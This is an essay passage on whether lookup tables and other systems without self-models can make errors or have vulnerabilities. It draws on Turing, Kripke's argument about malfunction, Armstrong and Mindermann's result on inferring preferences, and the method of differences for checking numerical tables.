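# Whether Systems Without Self-Models Can Make Errors or Have Vulnerabilities

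## What is being asked: errors, vulnerabilities, lookup tables and self-models

A lookup table stores an output for every possible input and retrieves it without further calculation. Printed tables of sines work this way, and so does much of the logic inside programmable chips. People call such a table wrong when it has a bad entry, and security engineers call the system around it vulnerable when an attacker could exploit that entry. But an ordinary lookup table has no self-model, which is a system's internal representation of its own behaviour, states or abilities. Philosophers of mind and computation disagree about what justifies calling such a table wrong, and about whether something that could never register a mistake can make one. Similar questions come up in software security, game theory and machine learning, where researchers routinely assess fixed strategies and classifiers for errors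 and weaknesses.

### One changed row

The middle column below gives the majority value of three bits, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand column differs only for the input 011.

| Input | Majority value | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | **0** |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

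A machine uses either column by treating the three input bits as an address and reading the bit stored there. Engineers use the majority function to combine the outputs of three copies of a circuit, so that one faulty copy cannot determine the result.

Most people would call the changed entry wrong because two of the three bits in 011 are 1. That explanation assumes the right-hand column should give the majority, but nothing in the column specifies this. Considered apart from its history, the column defines a function whose value is 1 exactly when the first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. A committee of three could use this function if a motion passed only when the majority included the chair. If the first bit records the chair's vote, every entry in the right-hand column is correct, and the middle column contains a mistake because it lets the two ordinary members outvote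 the chair. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the eight entries, and each is a correct table of the function it defines.

The entry for 011 is therefore wrong only by some standard that determines the right output. The standard might be a specification (a statement of what a system is supposed to do), a purpose such as counting the committee's votes, or the facts. The table apparently doesn't need to contain anything about itself for the entry to be wrong, since anyone can find the error by counting the 1s in the input and looking at the entry. Some philosophers disagree.

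### The mapping and the device

"Changing one row" can mean two things. A mapping pairs each possible input with an output, without specifying how the output is produced. The majority mapping is the set of ordered pairs (000, 0), (001, 0) and so on down to (111, 1), and a small circuit of AND and OR gates can implement it as well as a stored list can. Replacing (011, 1) with (011, 0) gives a different set, just as {3, 5, 8} is a different set from {3, 5, 7} and not a damaged version of it. The majority mapping itself is unchanged, since a mapping cannot wear out or break.

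Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for thinking machines, made a related point in answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. Turing argued that the claim confuses two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designer intended. By definition, abstract machines cannot make these errors, because they are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects". "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when the machine's output signals have some meaning, as when it types a false proposition. Turing's deliberately perverse example is a machine that only types "0 = 1" over and over, even though its machinery may be working perfectly.

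Radiation can damage physical lookup tables. *Identifying Radiation-Induced Micro-SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* (Pérez-Celis, Thurlow and Wirthlin, 2021) studies this damage in field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic engineers configure after manufacture by filling in many small lookup tables. In one of the paper's examples, a particle strike flips one of the 16 bits that determine the logic of a four-input table. This changes the last gate of the equivalent circuit from XOR (1 when its two inputs differ) to OR (1 when at least one input is 1). To find such flips during neutron-beam tests, a controller outside the chip repeatedly read the chip's memory, compared it with a "golden copy" of what the memory should hold, and repaired any differences. The golden copy is the standard for error in this procedure. Because OR is also a valid gate, a single readout without that copy would not show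 that anything was wrong.

A lookup table, whether on a chip or on paper, is therefore a physical thing that can break, and at any given time it implements some mapping. In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) defines an abstract computational structure as a complete mapping from possible input strings to possible output strings. A computing system has that structure when the mapping correctly describes both what the system does and what it would do if given other inputs. Tucker also restricts which mappings count, because otherwise every physical object would compute everything. Since the definition covers inputs the system never receives, the changed table implements the chair's-veto function even during a week when nobody feeds it 011.

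### Error, malfunction, misrepresentation, vulnerability

Suppose three smoke sensors provide the lookup table's inputs, and an output of 1 rings a fire bell. We can then distinguish four criticisms that sound alike.

An error, in the plainest sense, is an output that differs from the one the standard specifies. Machine-learning researchers define it by comparing two mappings. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018), h is the classifier's mapping from inputs to labels and c is the ground truth, which gives the correct labels. The classifier errs on an input x when h(x) ≠ c(x), whether or not h contains any representation of c. Its risk is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the majority function is the ground truth and all eight inputs are equally likely, the changed table has a risk of 1/8. If 011 never comes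 up, the risk is 0, although people would still call that entry wrong.

Malfunction is a device's failure to do what it is supposed to do. It covers more than wrong outputs. Tucker points out that if the battery dies, the system fails to compute what it should, but it is not computing wrongly, because it is not computing at all.

A misrepresentation is a state that represents something as being other than it is. If a silent bell means that there is no fire, then silence during a fire misrepresents the building. A device can misrepresent without malfunctioning, and vice versa. Suppose there is no fire, but steam from the kitchen sets off the second and third sensors. With the changed table, the bell stays silent, which is a malfunction, but the silence is accurate. With the intact table, the bell rings as the table's specification requires, but the ringing misrepresents the building.

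A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can use to make a system violate a standard it is meant to meet. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* entry, part of a terminology database on digital records, quotes the internet security glossary RFC 4949, which mentions the standard explicitly by describing a flaw that "could be exploited to violate the system's security policy". Both definitions use "could" because vulnerability is a modal notion. It concerns what an adversary could bring about, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

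In the fire bell's changed table, all four rows that begin with 0 have the output 0. An arsonist who disables the first sensor, so that it always reads 0, therefore keeps the bell from ringing whatever the other two sensors report. The alarm may have hung on the wall for ten years without giving a wrong output, but it was vulnerable the whole time. A wrong entry is already conditional in a way, since it fixes what would happen if 011 arrived. Vulnerability also involves somebody who can make that input arrive. Diochnos and colleagues similarly define adversarial risk by whether a misclassified input exists near the original one.

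The intact majority table withstands the loss of any one sensor, but an arsonist who can reach two of them can still silence the alarm, even though every entry is correct as a count of votes. The weakness is the decision to rely on a majority vote in a building where an intruder can reach two sensors. This fits the remark by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase. A system can therefore be vulnerable even if its mapping has no wrong entries. Someone who had only the eight pairs could not detect the vulnerability, because the pairs include neither the standard (ring if there is a fire) nor what the attacker can reach.

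### Four grades of self-relation

The phrase "know about itself" covers so many things that it is hard to discuss whether a system must know about itself to err. At least four grades of self-knowledge need separate names.

The majority table has no self-relation. Each of its eight stored bits specifies only the output for one input, and none carries information about another bit or about the table as a whole.

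**A failure signal.** Suppose an engineer adds a ninth bit that records whether the number of 1s among the eight outputs is even or odd. The majority column has four 1s, so the ninth bit records "even". If a particle strike changes the entry for 011 from 1 to 0, three 1s remain, the record no longer matches, and a simple circuit can raise a flag. The device now has error detection in a thin sense, meaning that it can register that one of its own states or actions has gone wrong. The flag doesn't show which entry changed or what it should be. Real memories use richer codes but have a similar limit. *Radiation tolerance of online trigger system for COMET Phase-I* (2020), on the electronics of a particle-physics experiment, explains that an error-correcting code can generally repair a single flipped bit but can only detect that several bits have flipped. The flag also only indicates a departure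 from what was originally stored, so if the engineer had loaded the chair's-veto column by mistake and computed the ninth bit from it, that mistake would not raise the flag.

A system has a **self-model** if it represents how it behaves or what it can do. Turing thought it clear that a machine could be its own subject matter in this sense, since it could help write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. A self-model need not come with a failure signal. Suppose a chip holds the changed column and an exact duplicate, which it uses to forecast its own outputs. For 011, both the forecast and the output are 0. The self-model is accurate and the chip detects no discrepancy, but the bell stays silent while two of the three sensors are indicating smoke.

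Someone who has the **concept of error** understands that things may not be as one takes them to be. Such a person can wonder whether a sum is right, whether their own or someone else's, even when nothing suggests it is wrong. Neither a parity flag nor a system's forecast of its own outputs, however detailed, obviously comes close to this understanding.

### Two questions

Does an error require a standard from outside a system's mapping from inputs to outputs? And must the system itself represent that standard, or its own behaviour, to make an error?

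Answering yes to the first question does not require answering yes to the second. In the fire alarm with the changed table, the entry for 011 is wrong only by the standard of majority, but nothing so far shows that the alarm itself must contain that standard. The standard comes from the people who wanted a bell that rings when most of the sensors report smoke. The eight bits represent neither that wish nor themselves. A person who still denies that the alarm made an error needs a further premise, perhaps that only the people who build and use alarms can make mistakes. That premise may be true, but it does not follow from the need for an outside standard.

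A standard outside the mapping can still be inside the device. An engineer could keep a golden copy of the table on the same chip, and the chip would then hold a standard for its own table, at least in a thin sense. But the copy is a second mapping that could also contain the wrong function, so something beyond it would have to determine whether it was the right copy.

Much of the disagreement over the first question is about where the standard comes from. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs from a 1984 lecture Saul Kripke's view that a physical object malfunctions only relative to a program that someone takes it to implement. For Gualtiero Piccinini, the standard comes from a computing mechanism's function, which designers or users can give it. Tucker holds that a system's structure determines what it computes, while external norms determine what it should compute.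 Dewhurst (2020) replies in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that a computing system always follows the rule built into its present structure, so what people call miscomputations are really hardware problems or mistakes by designers, programmers or users. In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) argue that norm-based accounts of computation have trouble explaining how a system could break the norm and still be computing.

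On the second question, Turing saw "no reason at all" to deny that a machine can make errors of conclusion, and required only that its outputs have a meaning. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, holds that a system cannot represent anything, truly or falsely, unless it can detect its own errors. The philosopher Donald Davidson required more, arguing that nobody can have a belief, and so a mistaken one, without the concept of a mistake.

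## Whether behaviour alone can show that a system is malfunctioning or irrational

The fire bell's changed entry was wrong by the standard of majority voting. Someone who found the bell in a derelict building, without any documents, could judge it only by its behaviour. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that behaviour alone could not show such a person that a machine was malfunctioning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about choices. Even someone who knew what an agent would do in every situation could not work out from that alone what the agent wanted or whether it was good at getting it.

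### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke argued against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, much as a step in a program is whatever plays a certain role in a computation. A mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear and an electronic adder by sending a pulse, so functionalists identify carrying with the role both play rather than with either mechanism. Kripke challenged the assumption that a physical machine runs one particular program, which had seemed safe; the most popular objection to functionalism was that it leaves out what pain feels like. His argument appears briefly in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and at length in the 1984 lecture, from which Burgess reconstructs it.

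The argument starts from the fact that physical machines are limited and unreliable. If a machine must be able to give the product of any two numbers to count as multiplying, no real machine multiplies. Kripke spent much of the lecture on finite automata, idealised machines with a fixed amount of storage, which can add but cannot multiply. An adder working from right to left only has to remember what it carries, while a multiplier has to remember more as the numbers get longer. A Turing machine has unlimited storage and can multiply, but it is a mathematical object, and Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name for it. The machines that people build to run such programs sometimes give wrong answers and eventually stop working.

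The next premise is that any record of outputs fits more than one function. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product when the inputs are less than some number N, and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number that people or machines will ever use, every answer a multiplying machine has given is also the correct answer for nultiplication, so we can't tell from the record which of the two functions the machine computes.

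Kripke's central point is that nothing physical about a machine determines which program it is supposed to implement, and so what counts as its going wrong. This answers the obvious reply that a multiplying machine would give the product of larger numbers too if nothing went wrong. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and modern physics does not explain things by what they are supposed to do. So "x is malfunctioning" doesn't express a physical property of x, as "x is hot" does. It is short for "x is malfunctioning considered as an implementation of program y", which arguably does express a physical property once y is specified. For example, a machine that returns zero for two gigantic inputs is malfunctioning considered as a multiplier, but working properly considered as a nultiplier.

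We rarely notice that calling a machine's behaviour a malfunction depends on what program it was meant to run, because people built the machines we use to run particular programs, and we take those programs for granted. Kripke imagined a programmer who deliberately makes use of melting wires and slipping gears. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Kripke observes that "a machine that is malfunctioning for me is behaving perfectly for him". Engineers do something similar in practice. A reader of the philosopher Edward Feser's blog post on the argument pointed out that they design fuses to burn out.

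The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a remark by Turner, a philosopher of computer science, that helps explain why watching a machine for longer doesn't show whether it is malfunctioning. If a computer fails to meet its specification, the buyer expects the manufacturer to replace the computer, not revise the specification. But when a scientific theory disagrees with the thing it describes, the theory has to change. Somebody who has only the behaviour of an unknown machine is in the scientist's position. Each surprising output is a reason to revise the description of what the machine does, and is not by itself a reason to conclude that the machine is malfunctioning.

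### What the machine would do if nothing went wrong

We do seem to know what a calculator would do with a fresh battery, which gives the reply about ideal conditions some support. The reply belongs to a view called dispositionalism. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositionalists similarly hold that a person means addition by "plus" if that person would answer with the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022, substantially revised November 2026) still treats dispositionalism as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to Kripke's puzzle about meaning.

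The ideal conditions are hard to specify. Kripke considered two ways to specify them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. We could describe them in purely physical terms, such as a longer life and a brain with more matter in it. But nobody knows what would happen under those conditions, and Kripke remarks that the experiment might drive its subject insane. We could also say that people would give the sum if they could carry out their intentions about very large numbers. That works only if they intended to add, which is what the ideal conditions were meant to establish.

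Calculators raise the same difficulty. How a calculator would behave with more memory depends on how someone connects the memory, and how it would behave if it ran its program perfectly depends on which program it has. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle, because we cannot know which function a machine computes without idealising its behaviour, and how we idealise it depends on which function we take it to compute.

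Dispositionalism also has trouble with consistent mistakes. Suppose someone answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say that this person is adding and getting it wrong. But if the answers alone determine which function a person is computing, this person isn't adding at all. Likewise, a calculator whose sums are always one too low would be computing x + y − 1 correctly.

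Some dispositionalists reply that the tendency to follow the rule is always present but something else interferes with it, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this reply fails because at least some of the interference is fairly permanent and comes from within the person. The comparison does seem to fail in such cases, because we can unwrap a glass to see whether it breaks, but a calculator's limited storage is part of the calculator.

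A more modest version of dispositionalism may do better. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* proposes a much weaker requirement than giving the sum of any pair of numbers, and adds a separate condition to deal with neural malfunction. This removes many of the supposed exceptions. The separate condition might be defensible for brains, because a doctor can recognise a stroke without knowing what the patient means by "plus". But the doctor relies on knowledge of healthy brains, which the patient's answers to sums could not provide. If a machine's origin is unknown, we have no properly working machines of the same kind to compare it with.

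Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defended the standard account of when a physical object computes something. Stabler took Kripke's complaint to be, roughly, that we cannot say without circularity that a physical system computes any particular function with an infinite domain. Stabler argued that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account answers this complaint, and so saves both functionalism and computational descriptions in general.

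Engineering practice gives this kind of defence some support. A manufacturer might specify on a chip's data sheet that it operates normally between 0 and 70 °C with a 5-volt supply. An engineer can find out what the chip does under these conditions without first deciding what it computes, because they are specified without reference to any program. However, the manufacturer chose that range knowing what the chip was for. At 150 °C the chip may respond to its inputs in a different but equally repeatable way, and the laws of physics don't make either temperature the normal one. Some operating conditions can therefore be described without circularity, but it doesn't follow that departures from them are malfunctions.

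According to Feser, Buechner replies that such appeals are circular. Anyone who claims that the machine would have answered 125 rather than 5 if it had not malfunctioned is already assuming that it is an adding machine. Buechner objects in much the same way to using natural selection to settle which program a brain runs, because for any program we suggest there is another with equal survival value.

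Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to physical computers in general. At any step, what happens inside the computer could be normal operation if it is computing one function and a breakdown if it is computing another, so the number of candidate functions grows as the computation continues. Buechner distinguishes weak scepticism, which leaves some source of evidence open, from strong scepticism, which leaves none, and denies that the argument is merely a form of the weak kind. Kripke's argument gives good grounds for strong scepticism if the machine's physical behaviour is the only evidence, but if the designer's notes also count, strong scepticism requires Kripke's much more contentious doubts about whether anybody's words have a definite meaning.

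### Looking at the hardware

Several of Feser's readers objected that we don't have to guess a machine's function from its outputs. One of them, a former programmer, said that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but logic gates are not, so we could tell an adding machine on an alien planet from one that computes an odd variant of addition. They have a point, because an engineer who traced the circuits and found nothing that compared the inputs with N would have good reason to rule out nultiplication as a description of how the machine works.

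The same inspection would also rule out addition on all whole numbers. Consider an adder that stores its answers in eight bits, so it can hold numbers only up to 255. When an answer is larger, it drops the ninth bit, so for 200 + 100 it gives 300 − 256 = 44. We can predict this from the circuit diagram, but we can't tell from the diagram whether 44 is a mistake. It is a mistake for a shopkeeper, but it is the correct answer for a programmer who wants arithmetic that wraps round at 256, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. We can learn much more from hardware than from past outputs about what a machine will do, but we still need a specification to determine what it should do.

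Even describing a chip in terms of gates relies on a choice about how to read its voltages. Burgess notes that "malfunctioning" strictly needs another blank, for how somebody matches the machine's physical states to the program. Inside a chip there are only high and low voltages. If the engineer reads high as 1, the changed majority table gives the chair a veto, as before. If the engineer reads high as 0, the same chip outputs 1 when the first bit is 1 or both of the others are, so the chair can pass a motion alone and the two ordinary members can pass one together. By the standard of majority, the wrong entry is 011 under the first reading and 100 under the second.

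### When the table is complete

Kripke's argument gets much of its force from inputs that nobody has tried, and a complete finite table has none. The majority table has eight rows, so anyone can test them all in a minute. Those tests show only what the chip did on eight occasions, and a particle strike could have changed an entry halfway through. But if we know the whole table and how to read its inputs and outputs, no rival function can agree with it on every row and differ somewhere else. Stabler states the problem only for functions with an infinite domain, and that problem does not arise for a finite table.

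We still don't know which function somebody wanted. We can measure how much this leaves open by comparing a single column of eight outputs with a standard, using each of the 256 possible columns in turn as that standard.

| Entries that differ from the standard | Number of possible standards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 6 | 28 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 |

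These numbers count the ways to choose which entries differ, and they are the same for every column. Whatever the table contains, it is right on every row by one standard and wrong on every row by another. An entry that breaks an otherwise regular pattern might make an observer suspicious, but somebody could want any of the 256 columns. Knowing the whole table therefore removes Kripke's problem about extrapolation, but calling the system "malfunctioning" still requires specifying a standard.

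One can accept this and still hold that malfunctions are real, not just a way of talking. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* defends the view that being a telephone is a real property of some objects, and that a telephone's malfunctions are also real. On that view, however, an object must have an intended function to be an artefact. An observer who knows that something is a telephone already knows roughly what it is for, and so isn't relying on its behaviour alone.

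### The same choices, three explanations

Calling something irrational seems different from saying it is malfunctioning, because people and animals make choices. A man who keeps buying lottery tickets and complaining about his losses may seem plainly irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann examined what an observer would need to know to draw such a conclusion. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, so that a machine can help them get it. Most of these methods assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the observer must work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

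Armstrong and Mindermann's formal setting has three parts. A **policy** π assigns an action to every state the agent could be in. A **reward function** R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of a state and an action, and represents what the agent wants. A **planner** p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and reward function would act exactly as this one does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in states that never come up, so watching for longer would add nothing.

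By Theorem 1 in their paper, for every policy π and reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also establishes that for any planner, and any policy that planner can return, some reward function leads it to return that policy. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only the planners that could not produce that behaviour under any reward function.

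A planner that ignores its input may seem like a cheat. Lemma 6 describes two further compatible pairs in which the reward does affect the choice. They are easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that a tenant opens the window whenever the room is cold and shuts it whenever the room is hot. The policy has two rows:

| State | Action |
|---|---|
| cold | open |
| hot | shut |

We can define a reward function R_π that gives 1 for whatever the tenant does in each state and 0 for anything else. Opening the window in a cold room earns 1 and shutting it earns 0, and in a hot room the rewards are reversed. The greedy planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so given R_π it opens the window when the room is cold and shuts it when the room is hot, just as the tenant does.

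Reversing all the signs gives −R_π, under which the tenant's actual choices earn −1 and the alternatives earn 0. The anti-greedy planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward. In a cold room, opening the window earns −1 and shutting it earns 0, so the planner opens it. In a hot room, the planner shuts it. This gives the same table. The planner from the proof of Theorem 1 returns this table even if every action earns 0.

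| Planner | Reward for what the tenant does | Reward for the alternative | Verdict on the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Perfectly rational |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Perfectly anti-rational |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing |

The anti-greedy reading is less strange than its name suggests. If we add 1 to every reward in −R_π, the order of the choices stays the same, and the higher reward now goes to a shut window in a cold room and an open one in a hot room. So the anti-greedy tenant wants a comfortable room but always does the opposite of what would produce one, while the greedy tenant likes being uncomfortable and always succeeds. Most of us would prefer the anti-greedy reading, or think that the tenant had misread the thermometer, but our reasons come from what we know about people and rooms.

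An assistant trying to help would hold the window open in January under the greedy reading and close it under the anti-greedy reading. The usual measure of the harm from a wrong choice is regret, which is the reward an agent could have expected from the best policy minus the reward it can expect from the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, about agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, to show that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because Theorem 1 excludes none.

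Irrationality, like malfunction, therefore depends on a standard that behaviour alone does not supply. Once we fix R and know how the world responds to actions, we can calculate whether the tenant's choices are bad by that standard. The two-row table doesn't have to represent R or the tenant for this calculation to work. But the table is equally compatible with an R by which every choice is the best available and an R by which every choice is the worst.

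### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Scientists choose between rival explanations of the same data partly by preferring simpler ones. Kripke discussed whether simplicity could show that a person means multiplication rather than nultiplication. Burgess reports two of Kripke's objections: nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and an appeal to what humans find simple would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis have since suggested a standard that doesn't depend on humans. They hold that some distinctions are part of nature's own structure, like the planes along which a crystal splits. Burgess finds this hard to believe but admits to having no argument against it.

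Armstrong and Mindermann use a well-developed measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Multiplication comes out simpler than nultiplication, as most people would want, because in an ordinary programming language the natural program for nultiplication is a program for multiplication with an extra test for inputs of N or more. Multiplication is therefore the better guess about what an unknown machine will do next, but its simplicity is no evidence that anybody built the machine to multiply.

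The measure favours the wrong explanations when applied to wants and planners. If a pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π, then applying p to R produces π, so any program for the pair needs only a small addition to become a program for π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in Lemma 6 are close to that limit, because each consists of the policy and a few extra instructions. For the greedy pair, the instructions are to assign 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest number, which takes a single loop in most programming languages.

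A realistic account of a human being is much longer because it has to include biases and their strength. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A good planner would have to reproduce the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the program longer, while the greedy pair produces the same behaviour without them, on the assumption that the person wanted to pay exactly those prices.

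Even if somebody finds the realistic pair of planner and reward, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back gives another pair that fits the same behaviour but attributes the opposite wants to the person. The reversal adds only a few symbols, so the two pairs are nearly equally complex. Preferring the simpler pair therefore barely helps to distinguish a person who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill and keeps failing.

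Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this argument. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and they point out that their overall claim would be plainly false in a language contrived to encode the true pair as the single symbol 0 and everything else with very long codes. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. They list the operations that convert a compatible pair into one of the three in Lemma 6, or into its own reversal, and call a language *c*-reasonable if these operations never add more than *c* to the length of the shortest description. For any such language, they prove that the three pairs are within *c* of the minimum complexity and that reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most *c*. They leave it to intuition how small *c* must be for a language to count as reasonable. The size of *c* matters in practice because the usual way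 to turn complexity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times less probable than another.

The claim that the realistic pair is more complex than the three simple ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality depend on many details that are not in the policy. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one. This evidence is only suggestive, because there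 could be a simple method that nobody has thought of. But even if the conjecture is false, the realistic pair would only join the others near the minimum complexity, and its own reversal would be almost equally simple.

Changing the measure doesn't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well would penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy again for each possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small modification of the planner removes the extra work. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three simple pairs. But an indifferent planner could then cover some states and a greedy planner the rest, which splits the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

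### What an observer has to add

Examining the inside of an agent might settle what its behaviour cannot, just as circuit diagrams helped with the adding machine. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and expect to, because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect him to win because he is so confident. The rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, and so are her estimates of who will win.

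If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two programs produce the same action here, but they seem to have different aims. Reading the code shows this only if a variable named "P_win" stands for the probability of winning, and a programmer can give a variable any name. For a human Alice, the observer would have to find the corresponding parts of her brain and work out what they stand for.

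We could watch Alice play other hands, especially ones in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would normally settle the matter, but only because we already assume a lot about what people want and how they think. They use the term "normative" for assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody could deduce from observations alone. Economists make a normative assumption when they treat a purchase as proof that the buyer preferred the thing bought. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods make another, that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their errors are random.

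Even a quite weak assumption of this kind can let us identify errors. If we assume only that the tenant prefers a comfortable room, we can conclude from the two-row table that the tenant gets it wrong in both states. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like this, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest. They think humans must already share many such assumptions, because people who watch the same behaviour often agree about who is being irrational.

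## Whether a table can reveal its own errors

An eight-row table can be filled in 256 ways, and somebody could want any of them, so its contents alone don't show that an entry is wrong. This seems harder to maintain for longer tables. A reader who finds 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 127, 216 in an old book will suspect that 127 is a misprint for 125, without seeing a specification or knowing who compiled the list.

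### The method of differences

Table-makers turned this kind of suspicion into a routine check. They subtracted each entry from the next, then did the same with the differences, and repeated this until a pattern appeared. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, thought it was probably the best-known check for a table with equally spaced inputs. A table of the cubes of 0 to 10, with the cube of 5 entered as 127 instead of 125, shows how it works.

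| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, **127**, 216, 343, 512, 729, 1000 |
| First differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 63, 89, 127, 169, 217, 271 |
| Second differences | 6, 12, 18, 26, 26, 38, 42, 48, 54 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 8, 0, 12, 4, 6, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 2, −8, 12, −8, 2, 0 |

Each round of subtraction lowers the degree of a polynomial by one, so the third differences of the true cubes are all 6 and the fourth are all 0. The fourth differences here are twice 1, −4, 6, −4, 1. These are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, the pattern that a single wrong entry leaves. The largest difference, 12, comes from the entries for 3 to 7, with the entry for 5 in the middle. Miller's rule is to divide this difference by 6 and reverse the sign. The resulting correction of −2 changes 127 to 125.

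Most tables contain rounded values, so their higher differences never settle at exactly zero. Miller calculated that rounding alone can produce a fourth difference of up to 8 units in the last decimal place, and that a mistake of about two units can go unnoticed among the fourth differences. Bigger mistakes stand out. In Miller's example, a five-place table of logarithms gives log 19 as 1.27857, with the last two digits swapped. The differences show that this entry is 18 units too low and should be 1.27875.

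This is about the strongest case there is for finding errors from a table's contents. The method locates the bad entry and recovers the right value without the user having to calculate a cube. But the fourth differences should all be zero only if the table lists a polynomial of degree three or less, and the reader has to supply that assumption.

The reader also has to assume that mistakes are rare. Suppose the table should have listed x³ + 2, whose values begin 2, 3, 10, 29, 66, 127, 218. Then 127 is the only correct entry and the other ten are wrong, perhaps because a clerk remembered to add the 2 in just one row. The fourth differences are the same as before, so the reader would wrongly conclude that 127 is the error. If the clerk had forgotten the 2 in every row, the fourth differences would all be zero and the reader would find no error. Miller warned that even after a table passes, "the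 possibility of systematic or coupled blunders remains".

It doesn't help to assume only that the table lists some smooth function. The polynomial

x³ − x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−6)(x−7)(x−8)(x−9)(x−10) / 7200

is smooth everywhere. It equals 127 when x is 5 and equals the cube at each of the other ten inputs. It goes its own way afterwards (at 11 it gives 407, where the cube is 1331), but the table stops at 10.

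The method can single out an entry because the table is redundant. Four values are enough to determine a cubic, and this table has eleven. Making the table fit x³ takes one change. Two different cubics agree at three inputs at most, so making it fit any other cubic would take at least seven. Anyone who believes that the function is a cubic and that mistakes are rare therefore has good reason to choose x³. Both beliefs are usually reasonable, but they come from knowledge of mathematics, clerks and printers, not from the table.

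### A rule with one exception

Someone might reply that simplicity is enough to pick out 127 as the odd one out from the table alone, without any knowledge of clerks. "The cubes, but with 127 for 5" is a short description of the table, and for a table of a thousand cubes it would be far shorter than the list. It divides naturally into a rule and an exception, and according to this reply, that division reflects a real pattern in the numbers.

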